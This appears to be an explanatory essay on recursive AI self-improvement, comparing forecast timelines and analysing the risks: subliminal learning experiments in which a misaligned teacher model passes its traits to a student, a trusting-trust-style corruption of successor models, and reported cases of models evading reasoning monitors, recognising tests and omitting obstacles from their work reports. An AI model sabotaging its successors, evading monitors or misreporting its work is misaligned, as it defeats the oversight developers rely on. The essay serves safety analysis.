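The shortest well-known timetable is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives the odds that AI will soon be able to build its own successor. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and he is also one of the 22 authors of the paper by Chan and colleagues, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Davidson. For the runaway itself, Davidson and Houlden (2025) made a separate estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

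Others expect a slower process, including Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Many of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

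| Forecast | Until AI can do the work | After that | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI automates coding in 2027 | Superintelligence within about a year | Each stage of AI multiplies the speed of research |
| Clark | More than 60% likely by the end of 2028 | No figure | Recent gains in research skills continue |
| Chan and colleagues | Projects that take people months, by mid-2028 | Progress ten times as fast after about 1.5 years | Past returns to research hold, with no other bottleneck |
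| Davidson and Houlden | Takes full automation as given | About 60% likely to fit over three years of progress into one | Better software alone drives progress |
| Naam | Expects it, but gives no date | No runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough | Returns to research keep diminishing |
| Karpathy | AGI about a decade away | Effects blend into ordinary economic growth | Agents' remaining weaknesses take years to fix |
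| Narayanan and Kapoor | No date | Economic effects take decades | People and institutions adopt AI slowly |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century | No figure | AGI must beat strong professionals at almost all desk work |

#### The wait

Clark relies largely on how quickly AI has improved at separate research skills. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* lists some of his evidence. AI systems now score 95.5% on a test of reproducing research papers' results, and the top score on a set of machine-learning competitions has risen from 16.9% to 64.4%. The best systems reach about half the human score at fine-tuning other models. These are well-defined tasks, so whether 60% is reasonable depends on how soon AI can learn the research judgement that the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues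 lacked.

The mid-2028 figure comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes about half the time. Chan and colleagues report that it doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. METR's current tasks go up to 16 hours. If AI reached a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026, by mid-2028 the horizon would be about four working years if it doubled every three months, or about six working weeks if it doubled every seven. Projects lasting several months fall between the two, so the forecast could hold even if the faster trend slowed somewhat.

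Forecasts based on METR's tasks assume that success on them carries over to real research. Naam doubts this, citing the 15-minute research tasks on which OpenAI's agents reached 80% success. *AI 2027* had forecast 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times as long. Naam also notes that Anthropic reported no research task that Claude had completed entirely on its own.

A 44-fold gap weakens the short forecasts less than its size suggests. Agents would close it in about 16 months if their ability at real research doubled every three months, or in a little over three years if it doubled every seven. Naam saw little sign of such growth, because the July result was close to the average for the year so far. OpenAI's figures for October show clear gains on longer tasks, but a few months of data are not enough to establish a trend.

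#### The runaway

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would speed up after full automation. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or a loop strength of about 1.4. At that strength, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the current pace. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

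The ninth doubling in this calculation takes about 15 days, and infinitely many more would follow within the next two months. But training a leading model takes three months or more. The equation leaves out this time, so it becomes less believable as progress speeds up. Davidson's results suggest that retraining could cause a considerable delay.

The value of λ is also surprisingly high, since duplicated work should keep it below 1. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. More seriously, the plausible range for this ratio extends below 1 in two of the three fields, and progress would slow down at those values.

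Other simplifications make the estimate too cautious. It leaves out the immediate jump in pace that full automation would presumably bring and any gains in the AI researchers' intelligence. So 1.5 years is best read as an illustration of how quickly a strong loop could act.

An older estimate shows that a supposed upper limit can turn out too low. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), Hall imagined 30,000 researchers giving their jobs and salaries to AI copies of themselves. He assumed that computers and software would each improve at the rate of Moore's law. The copies would then grow about 3.3-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 5 billion people within a decade. Hall called this the upper bound on self-improvement.

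Hall's figures imply that software improves about 1.8-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has since tripled each year, and for most of that time people did nearly all the research. In his calculation, 5 billion researchers also make progress at the same percentage rate as 30,000, so it assumes that ideas get harder to find just quickly enough to prevent acceleration, which is the point in dispute. His observation that the slowest component limits the whole system has held up better, and it is essentially Ord's reason for expecting a floor.

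### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because they are about different things. Clark predicts AI that could build its own successor, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could master machine-learning research long before it mastered law or teaching. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is for changes in the economy, and a hospital might take ten years to adopt a system that a laboratory built in one.

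People also disagree about what counts as an explosion. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* asks how big, how long and how fast a rise in intelligence has to be to qualify, a question that can't be settled by measurement. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the label matters much in practice. He expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects before long, with or without a singularity.

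The choice of measure can change whether progress looks steady or exponential. CITP points out that chess programs improved at a steady rate for over 30 years on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, it argues, self-improvement would produce barely more than steady growth. But Elo is logarithmic, and Ord notes that the same progress looks exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. CITP's argument therefore depends on a reason to prefer Elo, such as evidence that each additional Elo point, or its equivalent in machine design, speeds up research by the same amount.

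Ord's test for an asymptote largely avoids this problem. If a quantity grows without limit before some date, its logarithm does too, so either measure leads to the same conclusion about whether there is an asymptote. The choice of measure can still affect whether growth appears faster than exponential, which is what most forecasters are arguing about.

Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether large experiments are indispensable, whether training runs can shrink to a few weeks, and what the value of λ/β is. That value is hard to measure. CSET warns that new data may not settle such disputes, because people with different views start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

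Differing definitions also cannot explain the whole gap between 2028 and 2050. If AI could build its own successors by the end of 2028 and progress became ten times as fast within two years, it would be strange for AI to need another twenty years to outperform professionals at desk work. Accepting the panel's date means believing that AI research will take much longer to automate, that the feedback loop will be weak, or that its gains will not spread to other work. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

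Generation time should be one of the easier facts to establish, since companies know when they start training a model and when they put it to work. Ord suggests requiring them to report it, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. If generations keep getting shorter as AI does more of the work, a fast runaway becomes more likely. If they stay at several months, any acceleration will have to come from larger gains in each generation.

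## How bootstrapping changes the danger

A very capable AI system would be dangerous even if people had built it without any help from AI. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement adds to the danger in four ways. Capabilities may advance faster than safety work, bigger jumps between models may leave less chance to learn from small failures, and a small lead over rivals may become decisive. These three dangers come from speed, so they would be just as serious if human researchers could work as fast. The fourth is that one AI system with the wrong goals could corrupt every system after it. This can happen at any speed, but only if AI systems help build one another.

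### The effects of speed

Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast. After a year, capabilities research would have made progress that used to take ten years, and safety research progress that used to take three, while a parliament working at its usual speed would have had one year to respond. Davidson told Transformer that it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously" during the period when the most extreme risks emerge.

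AI might instead speed up safety research just as much. OpenAI gives this as a reason to pursue an automated AI researcher, since the same system could work on safety. But according to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI also says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Alignment is the work of making AI systems' goals match what people intend. OpenAI does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

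AI will probably help safety research most where a computer can easily score the results. An agent can search for a training method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often, because software can count the refusals. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model would stay honest in a situation unlike any of its tests. Because capabilities research is generally easier to score, AI will probably speed it up more than safety research, unless companies give safety teams a larger share of their chips and agents.

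Companies also learn from each model's failures. For example, OpenAI found that two of its models had become easier to talk out of their safety rules, so it changed which high-risk requests they refuse (OpenAI system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Learning this way requires the early failures to be mild. If a company releases a model every six months and research runs ten times as fast, each release brings five years of progress at the old pace. The first serious failure may then come from a model far beyond anyone's experience. More frequent releases would make each jump smaller but leave less time to notice harm before the next release.

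Faster progress also widens the gap between competitors. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a company six months ahead of its rival is about 1.7 times as efficient. If both move ten times as fast and the lead is still six months, the leader is 243 times as efficient. The rival might close the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods. The leader would still need money, factories or weapons to turn better software into power, but its lead could become decisive if its AI systems helped it get these before the rival caught up.

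### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a program can pass a hidden flaw to its successors. People check a program by reading its source code, and they trust the compiler to translate that code faithfully. Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds code in two cases. When it translates the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. When it translates a compiler, it adds the instructions for making both additions to the new compiler.

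The culprit can then remove the cheats from the source code. Anyone who reads the code will find nothing wrong, yet each new compiler will have the flaw because the previous compiler inserted it. GCC's developers check a compiler by comparing its second and third versions, but this would not reveal the flaw because both versions would contain it.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) describes a remedy. Programmers translate a suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then use the result to translate the same source again. If the final output differs from the suspect compiler's own translation of that source, something is wrong. This works as long as the second compiler does not contain the same flaw.

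AI developers cannot simply copy this test. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can read them the way they would read source code. Two sound training runs can also produce different numbers, so a difference does not prove that anything is wrong.

AI systems also have more ways to influence their successors. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models played a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. The GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, put weaknesses into research software, or mislead researchers about experiments. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm but could undermine the safety of later models.

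This can happen even if the model has no bad goals of its own. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence future systems.

### Subliminal learning

A careful inspector might catch a false report or a strange line of code. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a way for one model to influence another that inspection of the training data can miss. Their basic experiment had four steps:

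1. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
3. They trained a student, which was a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. They asked the student in many different ways to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

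The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had been trained on insecure computer code and had become broadly misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers its developers did not intend. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions. The original model gave none, and students trained on a normal teacher's numbers gave them less than 1% of the time.

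The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base, meaning that both started from the same internal numbers, or parameters. It mostly disappeared when they came from different model families. A simplified calculation shows why. Let *t* be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. A small change *d* alters the model's outputs on the training examples by roughly *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix that depends on the examples and the starting parameters. If the student takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, its own parameters change by:

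s = η JᵀJ t

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is:

t · s = η |Jt|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait. If the trait affects the outputs at all, the student moves partly towards it, even if every training example is a list of numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different *J*, so the guarantee does not apply.

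The calculation covers only one small training step, and the effect seems fragile in longer training. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a small number of places in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

These experiments do not show that a trait would last through many generations of AI. Thompson's compiler copies its flaw perfectly, whereas a trait that lost half its strength in each generation would be down to about 3% after five. However, an AI system could deliberately reinforce a trait to preserve it. The ordinary routes through code, data and grading also do not require the systems to share a base model.

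Because of the base condition, the risk from subliminal learning is greatest when a company keeps improving one base model with data from that model's descendants. The company can probably make the risk much smaller by starting with a new base or taking its training data from an unrelated model. An unrelated model can also help check the results, much as Wheeler's second compiler does, though two models that learned from the same text may still share some faults.

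### Whether a slow process gives enough warning

Some people find the slowness of AI development reassuring. A program that rewrote itself on one computer overnight might give no warning, but a company needs months of training, large data centres and many employees to build a new model. Managers can cancel a training run, employees can raise concerns, and a government can inspect a data centre. If the process takes years, people may discover a problem in one generation before the company builds the next.

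This is a good argument that people could see a takeover coming, but it holds only if they still understand the work well enough to recognise a warning. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If they spent the same total time on review as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. The company can have AI do more of the reviewing, but then people rely on one AI system to check whether another is sound.

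Each step in this handover can look sensible because the results keep improving. But new employees may never learn to do the work, and experienced ones may get out of practice. The forecaster Jared Leibowich told Transformer that people can see that AI works without knowing how it works. If AI systems start to communicate mainly with one another, in code or language that suits machines, people may understand even less.

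The warnings may also become less reliable. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could, for now, still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

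A slow handover is therefore safer only if companies use the time to make sure people can still check the AI's work. One way is to have people repeat some of the AI's experiments from scratch. If 10 out of 1,000 experiments are corrupt, repeating 50 at random gives about a 40% chance of including at least one corrupt one, and repeating 300 gives about 97%. Whoever repeats the experiment must also be able to spot the fault. Repeating experiments would slow research down, so a company in a race has a reason to skip it.

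### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of automated AI research that call for extra precautions. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, warned that a burst of self-improvement could outstrip people's "ability to anticipate and react", as Transformer notes.

The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic's threshold is the doubling-of-progress test that Cotra describes, and the company's response reflects the February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

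| Threshold | What it measures | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
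| Anthropic | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | A published account of the risks and safeguards, with no automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Stronger security and a safety review, which also covers large-scale use inside Google |
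| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same review, with stronger security still |

Thresholds for what a model can do may give earlier warning than thresholds for the pace of progress, because a company can confirm a faster pace only after progress has sped up. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is a new generation every four weeks. If that pace had to last three months, three generations would pass before the company was sure, though it might recognise a superhuman AI scientist sooner. Anthropic avoids some of this delay because an expected doubling of the pace also meets its threshold.

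The ability tests that OpenAI used for self-improvement in GPT-6.2 are weak evidence of whether a model can choose a good research question, because they all have a known answer or a score. According to Mowshowitz, the models had to find out why research experiments had failed, write faster programs for OpenAI's chips, train a small language model more quickly, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and compete at machine-learning problems. Mowshowitz considers the tests sufficient only when combined with the experience of people who use the model inside the company.

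None of these thresholds measures how much a model has shaped its successor's goals. A model well below all of them could still write flawed training data for the next one.

### Proposals to slow automated research

A company's thresholds bind only that company, which can rewrite them. In 2026 the discussion turned to limits that several companies might share. Ord lists careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a cap on monthly capability gains, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some forms of self-improvement.

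In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic has said that it would slow down or pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI said that whether and how to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

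Elon Musk said in March that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wants advanced AI that works within limits and without a high degree of autonomy. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

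The main argument for a shared limit is that no company wants to slow down alone. A company that spends an extra month checking a model gives its rivals a month to catch up, and the faster research goes, the more progress they can make in that month. If everyone accepted the same delay, safety researchers and governments would gain time while each company kept its place.

The strongest practical objection is that cheating would be hard to detect. Inspectors can see a new data centre, but the software loop can run on chips a company already has, and agents doing AI research may look much the same to an outsider as agents serving customers. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help because they could see what the agents were working on, but only if the company or country admitted them.

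A pause could also make the next jump larger. If it stopped AI research for a year while the world's stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold, companies would resume with more than three times the computing power. A pause would also delay any medical or scientific benefits of better AI, and safety research that needs the most capable models. A monthly cap avoids the sudden restart. Exceptions for safety work could reduce the delays, though companies might label ordinary research as safety work to qualify.

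A cap also needs a reliable measure of capabilities. Ord warns that a tiny difference near the threshold can determine whether self-improvement explodes or fades, while measurements of intelligence are rough. Regulators may act too late if they wait for proof, or stop harmless progress if they act on the first sign of an explosion.

Sarma and colleagues found a lack of systematic reporting, so better information would help under any of these proposals. Rachel Steratore, one of those colleagues, says in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare. Companies could start by recording which models wrote, graded or selected the training data for each new model. If someone later discovered a hidden fault in a model, investigators would know which of its successors to examine.
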